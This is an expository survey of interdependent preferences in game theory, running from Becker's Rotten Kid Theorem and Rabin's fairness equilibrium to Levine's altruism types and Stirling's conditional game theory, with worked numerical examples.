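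Suppose a parent earns $100,000, a selfish son earns $20,000, and the parent always gives him enough to bring him up to a third of their combined income. He ends up with $40,000. Now he finds a way to earn another $6,000, but it would cost his parent $12,000. Their combined income would fall to $114,000 and his third of it to $38,000. He turns the opportunity down because he expects his parent to give him less, not because he cares about his parent's utility.

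*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) shows by examples that the theorem fails without transferable utility. Utility is transferable, roughly, when money can move it from one family member to another at a rate that their other choices don't affect. If the son's free time changes how much he enjoys each dollar, for instance, his parent's gifts may no longer reward him for raising the family's income. *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (Pollak, 2002) reports that interdependent preferences are now a widely accepted assumption in the study of families, but one can accept them without accepting the Rotten Kid Theorem.

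Altruism can also make a family worse off. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists are easy to exploit and may do undesirable things to protect themselves. For example, a father who knows he will always pay his daughter's debts might give her less money now than both of them would like. Altruists also find it hard to enforce agreements, because they are reluctant to punish anyone who breaks them.

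Sympathy can leave both players in a prisoner's dilemma worse off by making them unwilling to punish. Suppose each player can punish a partner who informs on her, and that punishing raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 4. Selfish players will punish, so informing on a quiet partner yields 3 − 4 = −1 instead of 2, and both stay quiet. Now suppose each player adds 0.4 times the other's payoff to her own. Punishing is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6 to her, so she won't do it. But a weight of 0.4 is still below the 1/2 needed to stop her from informing without the threat of punishment. Both players therefore inform, and each gets a personal payoff of 1 instead of 2.

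Bernheim and Stark's argument is compatible with Ray and Vohra's theorem, because an unpaid debt or a broken agreement harms the other person directly. The effect of altruism on a family depends on what its members can do to each other as well as on how much they care.

### Choosing for a group of friends

Interdependent utilities also matter when a group must make one choice for everyone. In *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014) model people who care about their neighbours in a social network. In their "local" model, a person cares about her neighbours' private enjoyment of an option. In their "global" model, she cares about her neighbours' total satisfaction, which depends in turn on their own neighbours' total satisfaction. The global model has a unique solution if no weights are negative, each person's weights add up to 1, and everyone gives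 some weight to their own enjoyment.

In their example, four people choose among three options. Call the people Dan, Ella, Fay and Gus, and let them be choosing a restaurant. Dan's order is pizza, noodles, curry, and Ella's is pizza, curry, noodles. Fay's is noodles, pizza, curry, and Gus's is curry, noodles, pizza. A favourite is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, add up everyone's utility under each model. (They print 3.3 for pizza in the local model, but their weights give 3.7.)

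| | Private enjoyment only | Neighbours' private enjoyment (local) | Neighbours' total satisfaction (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | **5** | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Noodles | 4 | **5.1** | 4.4 |
| Curry | 3 | 3.2 | **5.0** |

The local and global models lead to different choices of restaurant. Dan and Ella both care a good deal about Fay, so her taste for noodles has a weight of 1.5 in the local model. But Fay gives 0.6 of her weight to Gus and only 0.2 to her own taste. In the global model, much of Dan and Ella's concern for her therefore passes on to Gus, whose taste has a weight of 2.4, while Fay's has only 0.7.

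A computer can find the global solution by repeatedly updating each person's utility, just as Ann and Bo reacted to each other. If everyone starts from their private enjoyment, the first round gives the local model. People only have to report their own tastes and how much they care about each neighbour, so they don't have to know what their neighbours like.

Gus has so much influence partly because he gives 0.8 of his weight to his own taste, so when others care about his utility, they mostly add weight to his taste. If he cared more about the others, his taste would count for less. Simon and colleagues discuss an objection by Bell and Keeney that caring about total utility counts the same benefit twice and leads to endless calculation. Solving the equations avoids the endless calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a group should give someone extra influence because he is well loved and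 mostly thinks of himself.

### Whose units?

In all of these calculations, we assumed that we could measure different people's enjoyment in the same units. But the weights, like Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy, have no meaning until we choose a unit for each person's utility. Doubling Bo's utility numbers changes nothing about Bo, but the weight he gives to Ann's utility doubles to 1, and we have to halve the weight she gives to his to 0.25 to keep her utility at 6.67. If we left her weight at 0.5, her utility would rise to 12.

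The product *ab* is 0.25 before and after the correct conversion, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether a couple's concern for each other grows without bound. It does affect whether Ann cares about Bo more than he cares about her, since their weights were equal before the conversion and his was four times hers afterward.

Simon and colleagues reply that their models need comparisons only within one person's preferences. We can ask Ann how much of her own enjoyment she would give up to move Bo from one outcome to another. If she would give up one unit for an improvement that we score as 2 for him, the weight she puts on his utility is 0.5. If we score the same improvement as 4, the weight is 0.25, but we predict the same choices. This is enough to describe what Ann wants, even if she is wrong about how much Bo benefits.

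Adding up the four friends' utilities requires a stronger comparison, because the group's choice depends on how much each friend's points count. Giving everyone 2 points for a favourite and 0 for a last choice settles this by convention, but it ignores how strongly people feel. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) describes two children who must share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't much mind the chowder. Scoring each child's favourite as 1 and the other soup as 0 produces a tie. A parent who opens the chowder because Adam's feelings are stronger is making a comparison that the children's separate preferences among gambles cannot justify.

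## Can preferences depend on others' intentions and character?

In a system of interdependent utilities, Ann gives Bo's happiness the same weight whether he has just done her a favour or stolen her coat. Real people are more influenced by how others treat them. In the moonlighting experiment, players punished someone who chose to take their points far more than someone who got them through a roll of the dice.

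Theorists have two main ways to let Ann's attitude vary with Bo's conduct. They can make her payoff depend on beliefs, because whether Bo meant well depends on what he thought would happen. They can also make it depend on his type, so that she responds to the sort of person he is and treats his actions as evidence of his character. Both accounts can usually explain a single unkind act, but they lead to quite different theories.

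### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989. In an ordinary game that unfolds over time, player *i* has a utility function *u*<sub>i</sub>: *Z* → ℝ, where *Z* contains every complete path through the game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, write the 1989 version as

*u*<sub>i</sub>: *Z* × *M*<sub>i</sub> → ℝ.

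The new ingredient, *M*<sub>i</sub>, contains the beliefs player *i* might hold before play begins. These include beliefs about what the others will do, about what they believe, and so on without end.

One of their examples is a taxi passenger, Abi, who feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. Let *w* be her money before the tip, *m* the tip, and *μ* the tip she thinks he expects. Her utility is

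*w* − *m* − 2 max(*μ* − *m*, 0).

Each dollar she tips, up to *μ*, spares her two dollars' worth of guilt. Tipping more than *μ* spares her no further guilt, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. A tip of $3 is worth *w* − 3 to her if she thinks he expects $3, and *w* − 7 if she thinks he expects $5, so its value depends on what she thinks he expects as well as on what she does.

An equilibrium of a psychological game requires all these beliefs to be correct. Abi's ride then has an equilibrium for every tip she can afford, because she tips whatever everyone expects, whether that is $3 or nothing. Expectations alone produce these many equilibria, since the driver makes no choices and a passenger without guilt would face a one-person problem whose only solution is to keep the money.

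Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish these games from Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, where payoffs also depend on something besides actions, by the kind of beliefs involved. Harsanyi's players are uncertain about tastes or abilities that don't depend on what anyone does, and the theorist specifies the probabilities at the outset. Abi's guilt depends on beliefs about the tip itself, so a theorist can't say what her payoff from a $3 tip is until the analysis has determined what the driver expects.

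### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

The best-known use of psychological games is the theory of fairness in Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). It is based on the idea that people will make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. Rabin starts with "material" payoffs, such as money, and derives each player's full utility from them.

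To measure how kind player *i* is to player *j*, fix what *i* believes *j* will do. Each of *i*'s actions then gives *j* some material payoff. Let *h* be the highest of these payoffs and *min* the lowest. Let *l* be the lowest that *j* can get from a Pareto-efficient choice, meaning one where *i* could not have given either of them more without giving the other less. Rabin defines *j*'s equitable payoff as *e* = (*h* + *l*)/2. If *i*'s action gives *j* a payoff of π<sub>j</sub>, its kindness is

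*f*<sub>i</sub> = (π<sub>j</sub> − *e*) / (*h* − *min*),

or 0 if *h* and *min* are equal. Kindness can range from −1 to 1/2. Player *i* judges *j*'s kindness in the same way, from what she thinks *j* will do and what she thinks *j* expects her to do. If that comes to *f̃*<sub>j</sub>, her utility is

*U*<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub> + *f̃*<sub>j</sub>(1 + *f*<sub>i</sub>).

*f̃*<sub>j</sub> is positive when *j* is kind and negative when *j* is unkind, so *i* gains by treating *j* the same way. The 1 in the bracket doesn't affect *i*'s choice, but it lowers her utility when *j* is unkind, even if she retaliates. In a fairness equilibrium, both players maximise these utilities and all their beliefs are correct.

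In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs scaled by a stake, *X*, a suspect gets 3*X* for informing on a partner who stays quiet, 2*X* if both stay quiet, *X* if both inform, and 0 for staying quiet while the partner informs.

Suppose both suspects expect silence. One of them can give her quiet partner 2*X* by staying quiet or 0 by informing. Both choices are Pareto efficient, so his equitable payoff is *X*. Her silence has a kindness of (2*X* − *X*)/2*X* = 1/2, and informing has a kindness of −1/2. His silence also has a kindness of 1/2 toward her. Staying quiet therefore gives her 2*X* + 1/2 × 3/2 = 2*X* + 0.75, and informing gives her 3*X* + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3*X* + 0.25. Silence is better for her if *X* is below 1/2.

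Now suppose both expect that both will inform. She can give him 3*X* by staying quiet or *X* by informing, so his equitable payoff is 2*X*, and staying quiet again has a kindness of 1/2 and informing −1/2. His informing also has a kindness of −1/2 towards her. She gets *X* − 1/2 × 1/2 = *X* − 0.25 from informing and 0 − 1/2 × 3/2 = −0.75 from staying quiet, so informing is better for her at any stake.

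When *X* is 0.4, a suspect's utilities are:

| What both suspects expect | She stays quiet | She informs |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay quiet | **1.55** | 1.45 |
| Both inform | −0.75 | **0.15** |

So mutual silence and mutual informing are both fairness equilibria at low stakes, but only mutual informing is one at high stakes. Steady altruism cannot produce this pattern, because a suspect who gives her partner's payoff a fixed weight above 1/2 stays silent whatever he does, and one whose weight is below 1/2 always informs.

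The threshold of 1/2 has no empirical meaning, because Rabin doesn't specify the units of the material payoffs and regards his results as only qualitative. Although doubling a von Neumann–Morgenstern payoff function never changes behaviour, doubling *X* can, because it makes money more important relative to fairness. Rabin wanted this property because he expected most people to refuse a ten-cent share of a dollar and to accept a million-dollar share of ten million.

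### Why another payoff table won't do

A defender of the standard model might copy the four numbers above into an ordinary payoff table, which would have the same two equilibria. Rabin uses a different game to show that this doesn't always work. In it, a woman who loves opera and a man who loves boxing each get 2*X* if they are together at their own favourite event, *X* if they are together at the other event, and 0 if they are apart.

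Suppose she is sure that he will go to the boxing. If she thinks he expects her there too, she sees no ill will in his choice, so she joins him and gets *X*. If she thinks he expects her at the opera, he seems to be giving up his own *X* to deprive her of 2*X*, so she counts his kindness as −1. Joining him is then worth *X* − 1 to her and staying away is worth 0, so she stays away if *X* is below 1.

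He does the same thing in both cases. Only her belief about what he expects differs, and that reverses her preference between joining him and staying away. One number for each action profile cannot represent both preferences, just as a single table could not hold Ann's payoffs for both an opera-loving and a film-loving Bo. Rabin mentions a possible solution, suggested by Van Kolpin, which treats a player's beliefs as part of her strategy. That keeps the formalism, but it is an odd way to describe someone who has concluded that her friend is being spiteful.

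### What the theory gains and loses

Kindness in this theory has to be voluntary. If the law forces one suspect to stay quiet, his silence has a kindness of 0, and his partner informs on him because informing pays 3*X* and staying quiet pays 2*X*. The theory can also remove equilibria. In the game of chicken, each player can dare or back down. Each gets −2*X* if both dare and *X* if both back down, while a player who dares alone gets 2*X* and leaves the other with 0. One player daring while the other backs down is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But the daring player's kindness toward the one who backs down is −1/2, and her utility from backing down is −0.5. If she dares instead, she gets −2*X*, which is better when *X* is below 1/4.

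Rabin proves that in a fairness equilibrium, one player is never kind while the other is unkind. He also shows that, if kindness varies smoothly, every game has an equilibrium in which nobody is kind, because a player who pursues her own material interest is at best neutral towards the other. This result may reflect his definition of kindness more than how people behave, since he counts an act as kind only if it involves a sacrifice.

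The definition also makes an implausible prediction about trust. Two partners have made 10*X* together. The first can dissolve the partnership, which gives each of them 5*X*, or leave his money in and trust the second. She can then share the larger profits, 6*X* each, or grab all 12*X*. In the theory she grabs, even when the stakes are tiny, because he trusted her only in order to raise his own expected profit, which the definition doesn't count as kind. Rabin thought sharing was a reasonable outcome and suggested that a later theory might let people reward trust.

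An equilibrium is also less certain to exist. Geanakoplos and his co-authors proved that a psychological game has an equilibrium if its payoffs meet certain conditions, including continuity. Rabin's measure of kindness can be discontinuous because it divides by the range of payoffs that one player could have given the other, and that range can shrink to zero. Rabin found no game without an equilibrium, but he could not rule out that such a game exists.

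### Changing one's mind during the game

In the 1989 framework, payoffs can depend only on beliefs held before play. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extend it to beliefs that players revise during play, and their main example offers a different account of trust.

Put Ann and Bo in their trust game. Ann can keep her money, which is worth 1 to her, or trust Bo with it. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 2 each, or grab, which gives him 4 and leaves her with nothing. Bo feels guilty about disappointing her. Let *α* be the probability that Ann gives to his sharing, and let *β* be his estimate of *α* after he sees her trust him. Grabbing is worth 4 − 5*β* to him. (The 5 has no special significance.)

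Bo can infer from Ann's choice that *α* is at least 1/2, because she would not have given up a sure 1 unless 2*α* was at least 1. His estimate *β* should therefore also be at least 1/2, which makes grabbing worth at most 1.5, so he prefers to share. Ann can foresee this, so she trusts him, and her confidence increases the guilt he would feel if he grabbed.

The argument works only if *β* is a revised belief. Suppose everyone expects from the start that Ann will keep her money and that Bo would grab it if he could. With *β* fixed at 0, Bo gets the full 4 from grabbing, so he would grab, and Ann keeps her money as expected. If Ann's trust can change Bo's mind about her, she can escape that equilibrium.

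*Dynamic psychological games* makes three other changes. Payoffs may depend on other people's beliefs, so a theorist can write Bo's payoff from grabbing as 4 − 5*α* and let him average over his uncertainty about *α*. This gives the same choices and is often simpler. Payoffs may also depend on plans. If Ann intended to trust Bo and then destroy whatever she got back, she expected nothing, so he can't let her down. Finally, the framework includes methods, like the reasoning that led Bo to share, for analysing players who do not coordinate on an equilibrium.

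Another of its examples falls between beliefs and character. Eva is looking for work, and her neighbour Fred, whose taxes pay for her benefits, sees how hard she tries and draws conclusions about her talent. She cares about the respect that follows. Her talent is part of her type, but her payoff depends on his opinion of it.

Belief-dependent payoffs are hard to identify, because an observer who sees Bo share doesn't see *β*. Asking him for it may not help. People who intend to share may assume that others expect it of them, so a correlation between stated beliefs and sharing is weak evidence of guilt. In 2010 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking recipients what they expected and telling the other players the answers before those players chose. The correlation almost disappeared. In 2015 Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner found that some people give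 more when a recipient expects more, while others give less, perhaps because they enjoy exceeding expectations. These opposite responses can cancel out in an average. Some people therefore probably do feel the kind of guilt described in the trust game, but it is a poor assumption that everyone does.

### What others do and what they think one ought to do

In Rabin's theory, everyone applies the standard of kindness written into its formula. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, the standard comes from the group. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe her conditions for a social norm. A person must know that a rule applies to her situation and prefer to follow it on condition that she holds two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people will follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people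 think she ought to follow it.

If these conditions hold, a player's utility is her material payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the person who broke it, where *k* is her sensitivity to the norm. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose the norm requires silence towards a quiet partner but doesn't cover how to treat an informer. Informing on a quiet partner lowers his payoff by 2, so her utility from informing is 3 − 2*k* instead of 3, and she does better to stay quiet if *k* is above 1/2. If her partner informs, she still does better by informing. Mutual silence and mutual informing are therefore both equilibria when *k* is above 1/2 for both players, as in the fairness theory at low stakes.

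With *k* and the norm given, this is an ordinary payoff function over action profiles. The expectations determine whether the norm has any force. A later version by Bicchieri and Sontuoso makes this explicit by modeling the game as a psychological game. Players may know of several rules, such as equality and efficiency, and assign probabilities to what each rule might require. A player loses utility to the extent that others get less than they expected under the presumed norm, but this loss disappears if she doesn't think the others will follow any rule.

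The approach explains why the same person might split money equally in one group and keep it in another, without supposing that her character has changed. But the theorist has to find out which rules people have in mind. Binmore's complaint about models with too many adjustable parameters applies here too, so a test is convincing only if it measures people's expectations first.

Normative expectations are closer to other people's wishes than the beliefs in the trust game are, but they still differ from wishes. For example, Bo may think Ann ought to tell him the truth about his singing and still hope she won't.

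### Levine's types

The other approach leaves expectations out of the payoffs and puts character in. In the model that Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed, each person has a coefficient of altruism, *a*, between −1 and 1, which others do not know. A positive *a* makes someone altruistic and a negative one makes her spiteful. Player *i* adds to her own money a weighted amount of player *j*'s money, with the weight

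(*a*<sub>i</sub> + λ*a*<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + λ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people respond to each other's character. Suppose Ann's altruism is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. If Bo's altruism is 0.8, the weight she puts on his welfare is (0.2 + 0.4)/1.5 = 0.4. If his altruism is −0.4, the weight is (0.2 − 0.2)/1.5 = 0, so she is indifferent to how he fares.

In the ultimatum game, suppose a responder is offered 2 while the proposer keeps 8. If she accepts, her utility is 2 plus 8 times the weight she puts on the proposer's payoff, so she rejects if that weight is below −1/4. With λ = 0.5 and an altruism of −0.2, her weight is about 0.13 towards a proposer whose altruism is 0.8 and about −0.27 towards one whose altruism is −0.4, so she would accept the offer from the first and reject it from the second if she knew their altruism. She can't observe it, but she can infer something about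 it from the offer and from the alternatives the proposer turned down.

Levine estimated the model from the last of ten rounds of ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues had run in four countries. He rounded each proposer's demand, out of $10, to one of three amounts.

| Demand | Share of proposers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

He took these groups to be altruistic, normal and spiteful types. The acceptance rates imply that some normal types accept a $7 demand and others reject it, so they must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The weight *x* they put on the proposer's payoff then satisfies 3 + 7*x* = 0, which makes it −3/7. If λ were 0, they would put this weight on everybody's payoff, including the responder's when they make demands themselves. A $6 demand, which he treats as having an 80% chance of acceptance,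 would then be worth 0.8 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = 3.43 to them, and a $7 demand 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = 3.71. A fixed level of spite that explains their rejections would therefore have led them to demand $7, but they demanded $6.

With λ above 0, normal types can dislike a greedy proposer more than they dislike people in general. The data are consistent with any λ between about 0.22 and 0.58. By his own account, Levine chose λ = 0.45 somewhat arbitrarily, with an altruism of −0.22 for normal types and −0.9 for spiteful ones. The ultimatum data provide very little information about how altruistic the altruists are, so he estimated their coefficient at 0.29 from the last move of another experiment, in which some players gave up $1.60 so that a partner could have $5.60 more. These estimates imply the following weights.

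| | Towards an altruistic type | Towards a normal type | Towards a spiteful type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic type | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal type | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful type | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

### How well the estimates travel

The final move just mentioned came from a "centipede" game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a growing sum or pass. Levine used the same estimates, unadjusted, to predict the earlier moves. On average, players' choices fell short of the best choice in his model by about 1.5 cents per game, compared with 14.5 cents in a model of selfish players. The estimates also fit total contributions in a public goods experiment tolerably well. Levine also shows that his model has the same equilibria as the selfish one in a competitive auction.

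The model does not explain giving in the dictator game. Nobody's weight on another person can reach 1, so nobody in the model would hand over a dollar, though many people do. The spite it implies is also hard to believe. By the estimates above, a normal type would pay about 22 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to a stranger of average character, and a spiteful type would pay about 69 cents. These two types make up 72% of the population. Yet Levine reports that a four-player experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, which gave people the opportunity to be spiteful, found very little spite. He concludes that people may retaliate for what someone has done, as well as update their view of that person's character.

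This is the main question dividing the two approaches, and an experimenter can test it by letting someone show his character to a third party. Suppose Bo divides money with Cy, and Ann, who has no stake in the division, can then pay a little to punish or reward Bo. In a two-player theory of kindness, Ann has no motive to do either, because Bo has done nothing to her. In a theory of types, she puts less weight on Bo's payoff if he is mean to Cy. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran experiments of this kind in 2004, and many bystanders paid to punish stingy dividers. So character seems to matter, although the bystanders might also have been enforcing a norm about sharing.

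Levine's model needs no new equilibrium theory, because it is an ordinary Harsanyi game with a particular payoff function. As is common in games where actions can reveal types, it has multiple equilibria. With the same estimates, there are also equilibria in which all proposers demand $7, or all demand $8, and responders learn nothing about a proposer's type from the demand.

### When my type depends on yours

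Suppose Ann and Bo are each generous to people who are generous to them. Whether Ann is generous to Bo then depends on whether he is generous to her, which in turn depends on whether she is generous to him. These descriptions fit both a generous pair and a mean pair, so they don't settle how Ann and Bo will treat each other.

Levine's model avoids circularity because Ann responds to Bo's coefficient *a*, a number defined without reference to her, rather than to the weight he actually gives her. If she responded to that weight, the two weights would be determined by a pair of simultaneous equations like those for interdependent utilities, with one sensible solution as long as neither person responded too strongly.

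Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat the problem more generally in *Interdependent Preference Models as a Theory of Intentions* (2016). In their models, a person's preferences over outcomes depend on her own type and on the types of the others. A type includes visible characteristics and a personality, and Gul and Pesendorfer ask when a personality is more than a label that the theorist has made up. Roughly, they answer by describing personalities in stages, each of which refers only to earlier ones.

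For example, there might be three personalities: a saint who is always generous, a miser who is always mean, and a reciprocator who is sometimes generous and sometimes mean. In the first stage, we list only the attitudes each might have, which are {generous} for the saint, {mean} for the miser and {generous, mean} for the reciprocator. In the second stage, we can use these lists to say, for example, that the reciprocator is mean to anyone whose list is {mean} and generous to everybody else. It follows that two reciprocators are generous to each other, even though the definition doesn't refer to how they treat each other.

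The procedure doesn't always succeed. Suppose there are two types, red and blue, and each is generous to its own kind and mean to the other. The first-stage list is {generous, mean} for both. At the second stage, both may be generous or mean to a person with that list, and the two types' lists remain identical at every later stage. We therefore can't describe how red and blue personalities differ without using the labels. If the two types wear different shirts, the difficulty goes away, because a shirt is a visible characteristic.

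The types in Levine's model pass this test immediately. With his estimates, the weights run from −0.08 to 0.29 for an altruistic type, from −0.43 to −0.06 for a normal type, and from −0.90 to −0.53 for a spiteful type, so no two types have the same list of weights.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's framework, payoffs also depend on every player's type. Unlike in a psychological game, they don't depend on what players expect one another to do, so the theorist can state everyone's preferences before solving the game. Gul and Pesendorfer use the framework to separate true generosity from generosity that someone shows because it will benefit them later. Discovering a personality takes a lot of evidence, because an observer has to see how Ann ranks the same outcomes with many different partners and must already know something about those partners.

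### Preferences about preferences

So far, other people's characteristics have changed how Ann ranks outcomes. Pierfrancesco La Mura and Yoav Shoham instead made preferences part of what she ranks. *Game Networks* (La Mura, 2000) summarises the construction, which begins with basic events, such as "Ann and Bo both go to the opera", and assumes that each person can rank them. It then adds events about those rankings, such as "Bo prefers the opera to the film". People can rank the new events too, which creates further events, such as "Ann would rather Bo preferred the opera". The set of events from all finite levels already contains every statement about preferences over its own members, so no further levels are needed.

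Under certain regularity conditions, each person's ranking at any finite level has an expected-utility representation. There is a probability *P* and a utility *U* such that, if event *E* can happen in several mutually exclusive ways *E*<sub>k</sub>,

*U*(*E*)*P*(*E*) = Σ *U*(*E*<sub>k</sub>)*P*(*E*<sub>k</sub>).

The utility of an event is the average utility of the ways it could come about. If there is a 0.8 chance that Bo loves the opera they are both attending, the shared opera has a utility of 2.6 for Ann, as it did with Harsanyi's types. But here Bo's preference is itself an event, so Ann can have a preference about it in its own right.

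La Mura considers all these preferences observable, at least in principle. That is optimistic, because nobody can let Ann choose what Bo is like. Even a complete ranking of events would not determine her probabilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Bo loves or dislikes the opera they are attending, and values the two cases at 3 and 1. We can multiply the probability of every event by 0.1*U* + 0.8, where *U* is its utility, and divide its utility by the same amount. The probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, and the utilities become about 2.73 and 1.11. The average is still 2, the formula still holds, and the ranking of events does not change. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory uses the same formula and has the same problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided it by giving people lotteries with stated probabilities.

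A ranking of events also doesn't determine what players will do, so La Mura adds the condition that a player never takes an action if she prefers another available one. He then represents games as networks that record which facts each player's utility depends on. In one example, a bully cares whether his opponent is strong only if he decides to fight, and the payoffs take 8 numbers in the network and 16 in a game tree.

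Each possible world in the hierarchy specifies what everyone prefers, so the hierarchy can contain worlds in which Ann prefers the opera exactly when Bo does. But it can represent only that their preferences match in those worlds, not that Ann's preference came from Bo's.

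## How does conditional game theory make one agent's preferences depend on another's?

Stirling's conditional game theory can represent one agent's preference as coming from another's, which La Mura's hierarchy cannot do. It also combines everyone's rankings into a single preference for each agent and an ordering for the group.

### Designing agents that have to cooperate

Stirling developed the theory with engineers in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to design artificial intelligences that assign parts of a problem to specialised subsystems. This saves effort only if each subsystem has its own utility function, because otherwise a central program has to make every decision and becomes a bottleneck. But subsystems with their own utility functions can work against each other, so the whole system may follow contradictory policies or come to a standstill.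 Stirling wanted subsystems that choose individually but still produce coherent behaviour.

Stirling thinks engineers need more from game theory than social scientists do. A social scientist's model only approximates how people behave, and people would behave the same way without it. An engineer's model determines what machines do, so it has to include every social relationship the engineer wants the machines to have.

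In his view, the standard theory has no concept of what is good for a group. He quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1957 that game theory does not assume group rationality and that group rationality does not seem to follow from individual rationality. The theory of coalitions doesn't provide such a concept either, because each player joins a coalition only for her own benefit. Behavioural economists add parameters for fairness and similar motives to the payoffs, but then solve the game in the usual way.

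That last complaint is weak on its own, since payoffs can reflect a great deal of concern for others. Stirling's more distinctive claim is that an agent may have no definite preference until it considers what someone else wants. He developed the idea in his book *Theory of Conditional Games* (2012).

### Preferences that wait for someone else's

A simplified version of Stirling and Felin's manager and employee, with numbers, will make the later steps easier to follow.

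Suppose the manager decides whether to launch a product now or wait, and the employee spends the month on either advertising or testing. The manager's utility is 0.7 for launching and 0.3 for waiting. If the employee supposes that she most wants to launch, his utility is 0.8 for advertising and 0.2 for testing. If he supposes that she most wants to wait, his utility is 0.1 for advertising and 0.9 for testing. His preference between the two jobs is undefined until he supposes one or the other.

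Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, give an example in which influence doesn't have to come from the person in charge. The chair of a company wants to know whether her cautious board would support a dangerous hostile takeover. She can email each director about the plan a week before the meeting or announce it at the meeting. The email gives directors time to settle on private opinions. If they first hear of the plan at the meeting, they also see who is willing to challenge the chair, so their preferences are more likely to depend on one another's. Under either procedure, all the directors have preferences by the time they vote, and the vote count doesn't show how those preferences formed.

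The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example instead of an older one by Ralph Keeney and Raiffa, in which a farmer buying land works out which climate he wants partly by learning what his wife wants. Readers might think of the couple as a single agent, whereas directors are clearly separate people.

The board example makes influence plausible, but it has other explanations. A director who sees nobody challenge the chair might vote for the takeover even though she still thinks it foolish, because she expects to be punished for opposing it. Or she might take her colleagues' silence as evidence that the plan is sound. In both cases, her vote depends on the others, but her underlying aims have not changed.

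### Conjectures, conditional utilities and influence networks

A conjecture is an action profile that we suppose an agent wants most. Stirling and Felin define it a little more loosely, as the outcome that the agent thinks should occur, for whatever reason. A conjecture covers everyone's actions, so the manager's might be "I launch and you advertise".

A conditional utility gives an agent's utility for each action profile, once we have supposed a conjecture for every agent that influences it. If Bo influences Ann, we can write her conditional utility as

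*u*<sub>Ann|Bo</sub>(*a* | *b*).

Here *b* is the action profile we suppose Bo wants most, and *a* is the profile Ann is evaluating. The profile *b* specifies an action for each of them, and it is possible that neither will take the action it specifies. In an ordinary payoff function, *b* would be an action Bo takes.

An influence network is a diagram with an arrow from each agent to every agent it directly influences. The arrows may not form a loop, so at least one agent has no arrow pointing to it. Any such agent must have a categorical utility, meaning one that doesn't depend on anybody's conjecture. If there are no arrows, every agent has a categorical utility and the game is ordinary.

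Stirling rescales each utility function, and each of an agent's conditional rankings, so that the values are never negative and add up to 1. When Bo prefers the opera, for example, Ann's payoffs of 3 for the shared opera, 2 for the shared film and 0 for each of the two evenings apart become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. When he prefers the film, her payoffs of 1 and 2 become 1/3 and 2/3. This puts her two rankings on a common scale, but only by convention. Adding 1 to all four payoffs in the first table before rescaling would give 0.44 and 0.33 for the shared evenings instead of 0.6 and 0.4, although both sets of numbers represent the same preferences.

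Conditional game theory then combines all these functions into a joint utility, which Stirling calls a "concordance utility" and later a "social model". It gives a score to every combination of conjectures, one per agent. The score measures how well the agents' wishes fit together rather than how good an outcome is.

Stirling and Tummolini illustrate this with two people who approach a doorway from opposite sides. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Their wishes fit together best if each wants both to keep left. If one wants both to keep left and the other wants both to keep right, they disagree about the side, but both want to get through. Stirling and Tummolini consider this better coordinated than a case in which one wants both to keep left and the other wants a combination that would make them collide.

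A high score doesn't have to mean goodwill. Stirling and Felin point out that in a war or an athletic contest, both sides may expect conflict, in which case it causes no controversy.

### From the conditions to multiplication

Stirling multiplies conditional utilities like conditional probabilities. If the chance of rain is 0.7 and the chance of a late train when it rains is 0.8, the chance of both is 0.56. Similarly, the joint utility of the manager wanting to launch and the employee wanting to advertise is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

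The similarity between the two calculations doesn't justify the second one. Stirling and Felin acknowledge that beliefs are not preferences "unless we engage in wishful thinking". Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as the probability of both events divided by the probability of the conditioning event, and the multiplication rule follows immediately. We can't define conditional preferences this way, because the joint utility is what we are trying to construct. Stirling therefore derives the rule from five conditions.

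Conditioning allows an agent's preferences to depend on other agents' preferences. Endogeny requires a group's joint utility to come from the preferences and influences within the group. This rules out a formula imposed from outside, such as a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which Stirling considers suitable only when the agents' preferences are independent. Acyclicity rules out loops of influence. Stirling accepts that this restriction makes the theory less general, and a later version by Ross and Stirling removes it. Monotonicity means that if some members prefer one option and the rest are indifferent, the group must not prefer the other option.

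The most important condition is invariance to framing. If we can describe the same relationships in more than one way using the same information, every description must lead to the same joint utility.

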